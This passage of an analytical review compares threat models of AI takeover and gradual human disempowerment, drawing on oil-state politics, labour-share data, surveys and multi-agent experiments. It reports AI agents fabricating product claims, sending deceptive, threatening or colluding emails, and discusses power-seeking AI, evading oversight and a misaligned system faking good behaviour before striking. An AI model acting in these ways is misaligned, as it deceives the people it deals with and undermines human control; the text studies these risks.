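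*Evolving Deception*, in which AI agents bid for contracts and revise their own strategies, has the same limitation. GPT-4o played the client, and the agents had no long-term reputation to protect. After one revision, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns with deceptive content rose from 64% to 78%, although nobody had told it to deceive. But Gemini won every contest when the researchers steered it towards honesty, though an auditing model still counted more than five deceptive claims per session.

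### What the market pays for

Other experiments added consequences. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had different written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors were free, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

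Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors cost money and fell from 37% to 10% where words cost money. The agents never learned the rules or how well they were doing, so they weren't scheming. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" survived because they saved money, but agents get more sums wrong when they don't write out their working. In a third group, where the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy didn't fall, so rewording the instructions can't alone explain the drop.

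This gives some support to Critch's story about copying, and to Hendrycks's argument that selection can spread harmful traits nobody chose. A company that adopts a rival's cheaper methods may unknowingly lose something valuable that was linked to the expense. But this market penalized token use so severely that an agent using 300 tokens per answer went bankrupt in six rounds. Customers also paid full price for wrong sums. As Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge, bad work seems less likely to succeed where customers check it.

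*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether a marketplace could reverse competitive pressure toward dishonesty without checking whether sellers' claims were true. AI merchants writing product listings under competitive pressure made up features at rates of 63% to 80%, even when told to be honest. They rarely did so when their products had no close rivals. The simulated marketplace lowered the reputation, and therefore the sales, of merchants who received more complaints than buyers' mistakes would explain.

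This penalty protected buyers by sending them to other sellers, but it barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest when each drop in their score also came with a short note telling them to reconsider whatever might have hurt their reputation and sales. If they kept the lesson in memory, their fabrication rate dropped by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and honest merchants kept all their sales.

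So the same competition can reward honesty or dishonesty, depending on the rules. The marketplace in this experiment had no rivals. In version 1c of Critch's production web, countries compete for companies by loosening their rules, and it is harder to see who would impose the penalty.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to deal with the same rivals for a simulated year. In 20 runs, usually with four agents each, the agents ran competing vending-machine businesses and emailed one another. They came from a pool of 13 models, and their instructions told them to make a profit but did not tell them to deceive or to be honest. Of the 2,583 emails they sent, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude.

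This rate fell over the year, with the odds of a bad email dropping by about 10% every 30 days. It should have risen if competition steadily eroded honesty. More capable models didn't behave worse. But an agent that had recently received a bad email from a rival had 65% higher odds of sending one back, so misconduct might spread between companies. Many of the false claims may have been careless. For example, the agents made 137 false statements about payments that they could have checked against their bank records. Li and colleagues had no comparison group of agents emailing one another without competing, so they can't say how many of the bad emails competition caused.

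### Cheap models and security warnings

American companies' use of Chinese AI models shows how businesses weigh cost against caution in practice. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China reported that this use was widespread (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Anyone can download the models, which are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and the committees found no American equivalent at the same price. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor among the users. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and DoorDash thinks it could take six months to replace one that is part of a larger system.

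The committees compare this to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Congress received a warning about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but phone companies, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and taxpayers later had to help pay to remove it. The comparison supports Critch's worry that people adopt what is cheap and then can't easily get rid of it. But Airbnb runs its Chinese models on American servers, which the committees agree makes user data much less likely to go directly to China. The companies may think they are taking little risk, and if so, competition hasn't forced them to give up anything they value.

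DoorDash would have to do the six months of work only once, but a more expensive replacement would put it at a disadvantage for as long as rivals kept the cheap models, which is closer to what Critch's boards fear.

A company that gives up a cheap Chinese model has to pay for the replacement, while most of the security benefit goes to the rest of the country, so it has little commercial reason to give up the model unless its rivals have to do the same. A government could try to make every company stop, but it would struggle to find out which ones were using the models. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so, as IANS reports, it can be hard to tell from spending figures how widely companies use the models.

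## Do institutions neglect people they no longer need?

Competition may explain why a company or government replaces its people with AI, but the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on institutions treating people worse once they no longer need them. No state is run by AI yet, but some governments have relied for decades on money their citizens didn't earn, and rich countries support millions of people who don't work. These cases don't involve the goals of AI systems, so they test the premise without relying on the takeover argument.

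### Governments that live on oil

The rentier states that Kulveit and colleagues cite get much of their income from abroad, usually by selling oil, and only a small part of their population helps produce that income. A ruler with a large oil field can avoid the bargaining over taxes that Tilly traced in European history.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, separates several ways oil could keep a ruler in power. The government can tax people lightly, which gives them less reason to demand a say. It can buy their support with jobs and favours, or pay for more police and soldiers. Only the effect of low taxes closely matches the premise in *Gradual Disempowerment*, partly because a ruler who buys people's support presumably still needs it.

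Ross tested the link with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and checked whether its oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for its earlier score, its average income, the size of its Muslim population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In a state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where oil exports were about 45% of GDP, oil lowered the score by roughly 1.5 points.

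Countries that exported food or other crops showed no such loss. Ross notes that farming employs far more people than oil does, and that its income usually goes to private owners rather than the state. This fits the idea that governments listen more when their money comes from people's work.

The evidence on taxes is weaker. When Ross accounted for the share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes, the effect of oil shrank by 17%, so low taxes explain only a small part of it. The effect of taxes also faded when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one. He mentions the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, although heavy taxes there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside.

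### The dispute over two centuries of data

Oil may not be the cause, because a bad government might fail to develop other industries and end up dependent on oil. Researchers often deal with such problems by comparing each country with its own past, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as geography or colonial history. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he did this.

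Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, extended this approach with data going back to 1800. They found no sign that countries generally became less democratic as they came to rely on oil and minerals. Looking more closely at 53 resource-reliant countries, they judged that more resource wealth went with less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

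Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and came to a different conclusion. They agreed that oil states had become more democratic since the 1970s, but found that other states had become much more so. The harm from oil therefore shows only when oil states are compared with other states.

They also objected to treating two centuries as one period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

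From 1940 to 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries that produced less than $100 per person became democratic more than twice as often as those above that threshold, and five times as often as those that produced at least $500. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with its own past.

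The timing is the best evidence that a government's source of income matters, because many of these countries had been producing oil for years before their governments got most of the money. But Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove the seizures caused the change. The size of the effect also depends heavily on when they assume it began. A large rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they date the change to 1980, but by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984. They think even this model understates the effect on dictatorships, because it averages them with democracies, which oil doesn't seem to harm.

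Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Smith and Waldner disagree in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They argue that any effect is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and they find no effect even there after correcting for survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Oil producers in Latin America have become democratic since the early 1980s, and the long-standing dictatorships in Mexico and Indonesia gave way to democracy at the end of the twentieth century. Ross's 2001 results were an early sign that the region mattered, since the effect of oil shrank by about 60% when he controlled for whether a country was on the peninsula.

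Oil money probably helps some dictators stay in power, but there is little evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships. This isn't enough to support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because they expect existing democracies to become less responsive to their citizens.

### People whom oil doesn't replace

Their best reply is that oil replaces much less than AI could. Oil income can free a ruler from needing taxpayers, but not from needing soldiers, officials or the people who run the oil wells. The last Shah of Iran had so much oil income that, as the sociologist Theda Skocpol observed, he didn't rule in alliance with any independent social class. But he still needed oil workers and the army, and in the revolution of 1978 and 1979 the workers went on strike and the army eventually declared itself neutral. If machines had pumped the oil and guarded the palace, he might have stayed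 in power, so the history of oil states may understate the danger from AI.

But the same history shows that people can lose political power without being neglected. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens generous public services and well-paid government jobs, but little power to change who rules them. *Gradual Disempowerment* would call this relative disempowerment. Qatar also poses a problem for the premise, because foreigners do most of the work there and receive far less than citizens do. The country needs foreign workers as a group, but employers can easily replace any one of them, so each worker has little bargaining power. Citizens' work matters less to the economy, but the rulers may still want their loyalty.

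Norway is a more hopeful case. Its oil exports were about 13% of GDP in 1995, more than Iran's share in Ross's table, and its democracy has stayed strong. Ross's model predicts that oil will do less harm in richer countries. For a country of 20 million people that finds a field producing $10 billion of oil a year, the predicted loss is 0.93 points on the 10-point scale if average income is $800, but only 0.16 if it is $8,000.

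Norway was also a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it saves much of the income in a public fund. This suggests that countries with strong institutions can manage a windfall well, which is encouraging for democracies that might one day fund themselves from AI profits. However, Norway still taxes its people heavily and relies on them to run the country, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed its people's taxes or work.

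### People who don't work

Retired people provide a more direct test within rich countries. Their employers no longer need them, and they pay less tax than they did when they worked. Yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. Governments would have little reason to keep paying them if institutions served people only for their labour.

Governments keep paying pensions partly because retired people vote in large numbers. Workers also have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that abolished pensions would anger the people it needs most. Pensions therefore show that workers' bargaining power can also protect people who have little of their own. They provide less evidence about a society in which nobody's work matters.

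People with disabilities so severe that they will never work come closer to the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear, because they have never been able to threaten a strike. Rich democracies still support them, though often badly, largely because other citizens think it right. This is strong evidence against the claim that institutions will always neglect people they don't need.

However, this protection depends on who holds power. Nazi Germany murdered hundreds of thousands of disabled people, whom its propaganda described as a burden on the healthy. After relatives and church leaders protested, Hitler halted the central killing programme in August 1941, but doctors and officials went on killing patients by other means. The protesters had some influence because the government needed public support for its war. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, almost everyone would depend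 on the goodwill of others, and few people would have enough leverage to defend them.

### Workers' share of income

If the economy starts to need people less, workers' share of its income should fall. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century. Main Street Independent reported in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) that employees' pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of gross domestic income by the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

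These two figures measure different things, so they don't show that labour's share fell by more than ten percentage points in under two years. Gross domestic income is the total income from producing everything in GDP, so the two totals should be nearly equal. The main difference is that the 49.6% covers only employees, while the data behind the 60% also include an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

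Suppose a country's total income is $100. Employees receive $50, and self-employed people receive $10, of which $7 pays for their work and $3 is the return on their tools and premises. It is correct to say both that employees' share is 50% and that labour's share, which also includes the $7, is 57%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes another measure, which includes the self-employed but leaves out farms and government.

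| Measure | Whose work counts | Share of what | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one Kulveit and colleagues cite | Employees and the self-employed | GDP | About 60% for over a century |
| Commerce Department | Employees only | Gross domestic income | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Employees and the self-employed | Output of businesses other than farms | 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 |

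The bureau's figures show that the decline is real and began long before today's AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that labour's share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in early 2026. It then fell another 0.9 points in a single quarter, more than its average two-year loss since 2000, but one quarter is too little to show that the decline has sped up.

In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) compared the fall in workers' share of income after the pandemic with the earlier fall in the 2000s. They found that the share had moved with the business cycle much as it used to, and that shifts of activity between industries had played a similar part. Audoly told S&P Global (2026) that the share seemed to be falling across all industries. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the largest falls in the industries that use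 it most.

There are other explanations for the fall in workers' share of national income. The share falls whenever prices and productivity together grow faster than wages. Axios reported in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) that workers have also lost much of the bargaining power they briefly had when employers were short of staff during the pandemic.

AI could lower labor's share of national income without taking anyone's job. For example, if a company that designs AI chips makes enormous profits with a small staff, profits take up more of the national income. AI may also have replaced some workers or held down their pay, but these totals can't show how much of the decline is due to AI.

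Kulveit and colleagues recognise that labour's share is a limited measure, so they want statisticians to report AI's share of GDP separately. Today, a landlord's rent and the profits of a fully automated factory both count as income from capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Even with such data, a fall in workers' share would show only that workers were losing income relative to others. Researchers would also have to track what governments and companies did for workers to find out whether institutions served them less well as a result.

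Companies and governments in the United States still pay about half of the country's income to employees, and few would pay people they didn't need. The country is therefore a long way from the point where institutions no longer need people, which is when the paper expects the main effects.

### How much people still matter at work

AI companies may be the best place to look for work that no longer needs people, because their staff get the best systems early. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

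The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. The two statements are compatible, since AI can greatly speed up research that people still direct.

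The 88% doesn't reveal how much work those people do. An engineer who spends five minutes correcting an AI's plan counts the same as one who works on the code all week. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12% of changes need no human time and that the remaining 88% need a tenth of the time they used to. The average human time per change would be

0.12 × 0 + 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.088

of what it was before. Human work per change would have fallen by about 91%, even though people were still involved in most changes. The company might keep all its engineers and make many more changes, or it might keep only a few of them.

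Those few people could have a lot of leverage if nobody else could steer the systems, because they could stop the company's work by refusing to come in. Their leverage would do little for an accountant or a lorry driver whose job had disappeared. The premise about institutions therefore depends less on whether AI still needs some humans than on how many people would be hard to replace.

### People who rely on AI

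Some of the most detailed evidence about reliance on AI comes from individuals' conversations with it. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has distorted beliefs, makes distorted value judgements, or acts against their own values.

They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, push them towards priorities they don't really hold, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

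A small Claude model removed conversations in which there was little to find, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of the human grades. That is a lenient standard for a four-level scale, because a moderate case graded as severe would still pass.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
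|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user, for example someone in an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the first of these rates would mean that 76,000 of them could seriously distort someone's beliefs. Harm could also be more common than the table suggests, because a user who regrets following an AI's advice may never return to say so. But these rates come from a single week and from users of one company's product.

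About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms. The share was under 1% for conversations about software development, which made up around 40% of the total.

These findings matter for people's well-being, but they are weak evidence about institutions. Sharma and colleagues distinguish the harm they measured from the more permanent, structural harm that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Someone can understand the world accurately and act on their own values while every institution ignores them. Conversely, a nurse might let an AI write all her love letters while her hospital still depends on her work.

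Reliance could still make people easier to ignore, for instance if they trusted an assistant that told them there was nothing to protest about. Records of private conversations can't show whether this happens, so researchers would need to follow communities over several years and record whether people who relied heavily on AI voted less, organised less or got less from their governments. The study also found the least distortion in software development, where AI already does much of the work.

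## Which premises the accounts share, and where the routes join

Proof that institutions neglect people they no longer need would directly support *Gradual Disempowerment*. It would give less support to Christiano's account, which starts from badly chosen goals, or to Critch's, which starts from competition. The table shows what these three accounts, the takeover argument and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis each require to reach a catastrophe.

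"Required" means that the argument fails without the premise. "Helpful" means that the premise makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to stop in that account, but the argument can succeed without it. "Unnecessary" means that the account doesn't rely on the premise. An asterisk marks a cell that is open to dispute.

| | AI better than humans at most tasks | Wide delegation to AI | Failed owner alignment | AI that seeks influence | Competition | Failed coordination | Irreversibility |
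|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover argument | Required* | Helpful | Required | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Required |
| Christiano, Part I | Required | Required | Required* | Helpful* | Helpful | Helpful | Required |
| Christiano, Part II | Required | Required | Required | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Required |
| Critch's production web | Required | Required | Unnecessary* | Helpful* | Required | Required | Required |
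| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Required | Required | Unnecessary* | Unnecessary | Helpful* | Helpful | Required |
| Accumulative hypothesis | Helpful | Helpful | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Helpful | Helpful | Required |

### The disputed cells

The takeover argument can rest on a narrower premise than "most tasks". Carlsmith's version covers only tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion, so a system that is bad at plumbing could still take over. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires a much longer list of tasks, including plumbing, because plumbers who can still go on strike have some leverage.

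It is less clear whether Part I of *What failure looks like* needs AI that seeks influence. *Threat Model Literature Review*, which safety researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2022, calls Christiano's original post somewhat ambiguous on this and notes that his later comments suggest he had power-seeking in mind. The reviewers still analyse a version without power-seeking, because many readers understand Part I that way and because this version differs most from other accounts. They also find this version less believable, because people who face no opponent and no sudden jump in AI may be able to keep replacing bad measures with acceptable ones, perhaps using AI to help them reason. The table therefore marks influence-seeking as helpful.

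Christiano presents Part I as a result of failing to align AI systems with their owners, while Clarke suspects that it could happen even without that failure. The table's entries for the production web and *Gradual Disempowerment* reflect the view of Critch and Kulveit that catastrophe is possible even if AI systems obey their owners. Readers who share Christiano's stricter idea of alignment would change both entries to "required".

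Critch's slower stories hardly mention influence-seeking, but his fastest one features it heavily. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not need competition to explain why institutions would neglect people, but it does use competition to explain why people would give up their leverage in the first place.

### Discoveries that would weaken several accounts

Five of the six accounts require AI that outperforms humans at a wide range of important work. If progress stalled well short of that, only the accumulative hypothesis would remain largely intact. The abilities of today's AI agents make such a stall look less likely than it did when Christiano and Critch wrote their accounts.

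Better oversight could weaken almost as many of the accounts. Suppose researchers found a cheap and reliable way to tell what an AI system was doing and why. Developers could then catch unintended goals early, which would weaken the takeover argument and Part II. In Part I, people could tell a real fall in crime from a faked one. Critch's boards could check on their automated chief executives without slowing them down, though the companies would still have to agree on limits with their rivals. The discovery would weaken *Gradual Disempowerment* least, because a citizen might understand exactly how a ministry's AI works and still have nothing to bargain with.

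All six accounts require the loss of control to be irreversible, partly by definition, since a loss that people could undo would not be an existential catastrophe. The takeover argument and Part II can explain this easily, because powerful AI systems would resist any attempt to take control back. The other accounts rely more on dependence, lost leverage or ruined institutions. Evidence that companies and governments can stop using AI they depend on, with losses they would accept, would therefore weaken the gradual-loss accounts most. It would weaken the takeover argument less, because giving up a useful tool is easier than defeating a system that fights back.

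The accounts have less in common on the motives of AI systems. Proof that AI systems won't seek power would refute the takeover argument and Part II but barely weaken *Gradual Disempowerment* and the accumulative hypothesis. Every account uses competition as a premise, but only Critch's fails without it.

Jedlička identifies another assumption, not listed in the table. He argues that gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's and the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explicitly or implicitly assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. This is a particular problem for the accumulative hypothesis. Advanced chips need stable supply chains and data centres need electricity, so a collapsing society might stop building the technology that was damaging it. The AI already in use could still do harm, but the process would slow as the damage grew. Part II of Christiano's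 account has a similar difficulty, since its influence-seekers have to keep themselves running after the collapse that frees them from human control.

### How one route can lead into another

An AI system trying to gain power today would have to obtain money, computers and some way of acting in the physical world, probably without its owners noticing. If people had already put AI in charge of banks, factories and armies, the system would already have much of what it needed. Douglas cares about gradual disempowerment partly because it affects takeover risk, and compares this effect to that of a race between developers, but thinks it is more general.

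Delegation also makes misaligned systems harder to correct. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises Carlsmith's argument that people can correct such systems after deployment only if they have at least comparable power, and each role people give up leaves them with less power.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a takeover is 20% if people delegate widely and 5% if they don't, and that wide delegation is as likely as not. The overall chance is then

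0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

If a policy reduces the chance of wide delegation from 50% to 20%, the risk of takeover falls to 8%, even though AI is no better aligned. Work on gradual disempowerment could therefore be worthwhile for someone who fears only a takeover.

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a scenario that begins like Christiano's account and ends with something like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Many AI systems, misaligned to different degrees, spread through the economy, and at first each has some reason to obey the rules. Then one of them buys more computing hardware, spends more effort on improving itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat everyone else.

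Weakened institutions also make a takeover easier. A government whose citizens no longer trust it would struggle to organise a response even if it recognised the danger. Small AI disasters can make a takeover harder or easier, because they warn people but also do damage. If an AI adviser misled politicians, for example, the scandal might lead to stricter rules or leave the public unwilling to believe the next warning.

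The routes can also block each other. A takeover next year would leave no time for institutions to gradually stop serving people over decades. And if people gradually gave AI systems everything the systems were aiming for, the systems would have little reason to seize it.

### Disempowerment spirals

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a process that could be part of either a takeover or a gradual loss. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat reduces its victim's ability to respond to it, which allows the threat to do more damage.

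Their main example is a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The gang intimidates witnesses, bribes officers and builds a reputation that silences opponents. Each success makes the next one easier, so the gang doesn't have to defeat the police in battle. HIV similarly destroys the immune system that is supposed to fight it. Patients usually die of other infections that a healthy body would have survived, so a spiral can leave its victim open to unrelated threats.

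Douglas and Cotton-Barratt distinguish three abilities that a spiral can destroy: reasoning capacity (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation capacity (doing it), and coordination capacity (acting together as a group). The accounts in the table differ in where the main damage falls. People in Christiano's Part I lose the ability to see what is wrong. In *Gradual Disempowerment* they may see it clearly but lack the leverage to change it, and in Critch's production web they can't agree to stop. Kasirzadeh's scenario damages all three capacities.

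A spiral becomes irreversible at a critical threshold, which usually comes well before the victim has lost everything. A cult member, for example, may reach it when they have too little money and too few outside friends to leave. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt conclude that researchers should pay less attention to how a catastrophe ends and more to the period when people could still prevent it. They also recommend containing problems early and strengthening society's general ability to respond, rather than preparing only for particular threats.

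They think most existential risks, including most from AI, probably involve a spiral of this kind, but say they don't have a tight argument for it. Unless an AI became overwhelmingly powerful almost at once, they expect a takeover to involve a period in which the AI used its resources to gain more. Takeover and gradual loss therefore share a pattern but have different causes. The gang in their example wants power, while HIV has no aims, and different remedies would work against each.

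The idea also makes collapse look more natural than it is. The immune system defeats most infections, and many cities have driven out their gangs, because a threat can provoke a response that grows faster than the threat does. One reader of the article objected that people already distrust AI and would react once its power became obvious, so a misaligned system would do better to fake good behaviour and then strike suddenly. This is a good objection to gradual disempowerment as a plan by AI, but it has less force if companies and governments are handing over control for their own reasons.

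### When a few people end up with the power

A small group of people could also use AI to take power from everyone else. For an ordinary citizen, the outcome would resemble gradual disempowerment. But this route doesn't share the takeover argument's premise that AI systems won't do what their owners want, because a dictator with an automated army needs the army to obey.

A measure that protects people against one danger can increase another. Training AI to always obey its owner would make an AI takeover less likely but a coup by the owner easier. Training it to refuse illegal orders might stop the coup, but it would also give AI systems more say over which human instructions they follow.

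The boundary is less clear when power shifts slowly. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one co-author admitted that perhaps the paper should have included human power grabs. He said that the slower the change, the harder it is to tell someone grabbing power from someone growing to avoid being overtaken by rivals, and asked whether starting a company or a political party would count as a power grab.

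One way to separate the cases is to ask who could still change course at the end. If a few dozen owners could order their AI systems to share the wealth and the systems would obey, those owners hold power, however badly everyone else is doing. If nobody could give such an order and be obeyed, humanity as a whole has lost control. The first case could turn into the second, for example if the owners' children stopped checking what their AI did on their behalf.

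### How researchers have sorted the scenarios

Early comparisons mostly treated gradual loss of control as a type of takeover. In 2021, Clarke and Martin sorted seven scenarios by how fast AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems' goals go wrong. They defined takeover as any future in which AI systems make the most important decisions and have goals that humans would find undesirable. By that definition, Christiano's Part I and Critch's production web are takeovers even if nobody seizes power.

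Clarke and Martin put Part I and the production web in the same group, in which AI improves slowly, many systems are involved and people train them for the wrong goals. The main difference is how crude those goals are. The systems in Part I try to satisfy a rich mixture of human feedback and statistics, so the world keeps looking good to people. Clarke and Martin guessed there was perhaps an even chance these systems would leave some humans alone. The companies in the production web only maximise output. The cruder the goal, the sooner Clarke and Martin expected humans to lose the chance to regain control.

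DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which accompanied the literature review in 2022, instead separates the technical cause of a catastrophe from the path that leads to it. One possible cause is specification gaming, where developers reward the wrong behaviour in training. Another is goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations its training didn't cover. The path can be power-seeking by a misaligned system or complicated interactions between systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

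The DeepMind researchers placed Carlsmith's argument and Christiano's Part II on the power-seeking path, and Critch's account and Christiano's Part I on the path through interactions. This supports the view that the accounts differ in more than speed. But the researchers also traced the cause in each case to a mistake in how an AI system learned its goals. They listed Critch's account under specification gaming, although Critch denies that the cause is a mistake of this kind.

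DeepMind's researchers concluded that people working on alignment agree more than their disputes suggest, and the researchers' own preferred account involved a misaligned system that seeks power. This agreement is partly a result of what they chose to study. They focused on popular accounts in which the main problem is technical rather than poor human decisions about how to use AI, and admitted they had done little analysis of interactions between systems. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published more than two years later, would be hard to place in their scheme because its central problem lies in institutions.

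### What the surveys asked

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent the survey for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each possible explanation.

| Scenario | Median answer |
|---|---|
| One hostile superintelligence quickly takes over | 10–12.5% |
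| Christiano's Part II | 10–12.5% |
| Christiano's Part I | 10–12.5% |
| A war that AI made worse | 10–12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse of AI | 10–12.5% |
| Something else | 20% |

These figures are conditional on AI causing an existential catastrophe. Someone who gave Part I 18% and thought that AI had a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe would put the overall probability of Part I at 1.8%. Clarke and Martin later reported that the average for Part I was in fact 18%, compared with 16% each for Part II and the single superintelligence. That difference is much smaller than the disagreement among respondents. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

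The survey can't show how far the routes overlap, because its description of Part I excluded any case in which Part II or the single superintelligence also occurred. A gradual loss of influence that led to a takeover would therefore not have counted as Part I. The description also referred to permanently losing "some influence", which is milder than losing all of it. The survey came before both Critch's post and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Carlier, Clarke and Schuett said they would do many things differently if they ran it again.

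In the survey, about 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for a single sudden takeover since their first year in the field, though some may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), takeover by misaligned AI was still the most common story. Some researchers rejected its assumptions, and some emphasized instability, extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions more.

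More recent surveys often group extinction with permanent disempowerment, two outcomes that this comparison needs to separate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered the original question gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. Before the public event, held at Harvard, the audience gave an average of 50.5%. The gap doesn't show that experts' opinions moved that far, because people who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the wording had changed slightly. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

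Someone who expects a robot army and someone who expects a slow loss of bargaining power could give the same answer to any of these questions. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* put the chance of gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power at around 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10% after precautions. His first figure still combines the loss of control by all humans with the seizure of control by a few. A more useful survey would ask about those two outcomes separately, and ask how likely each makes a later takeover by AI.
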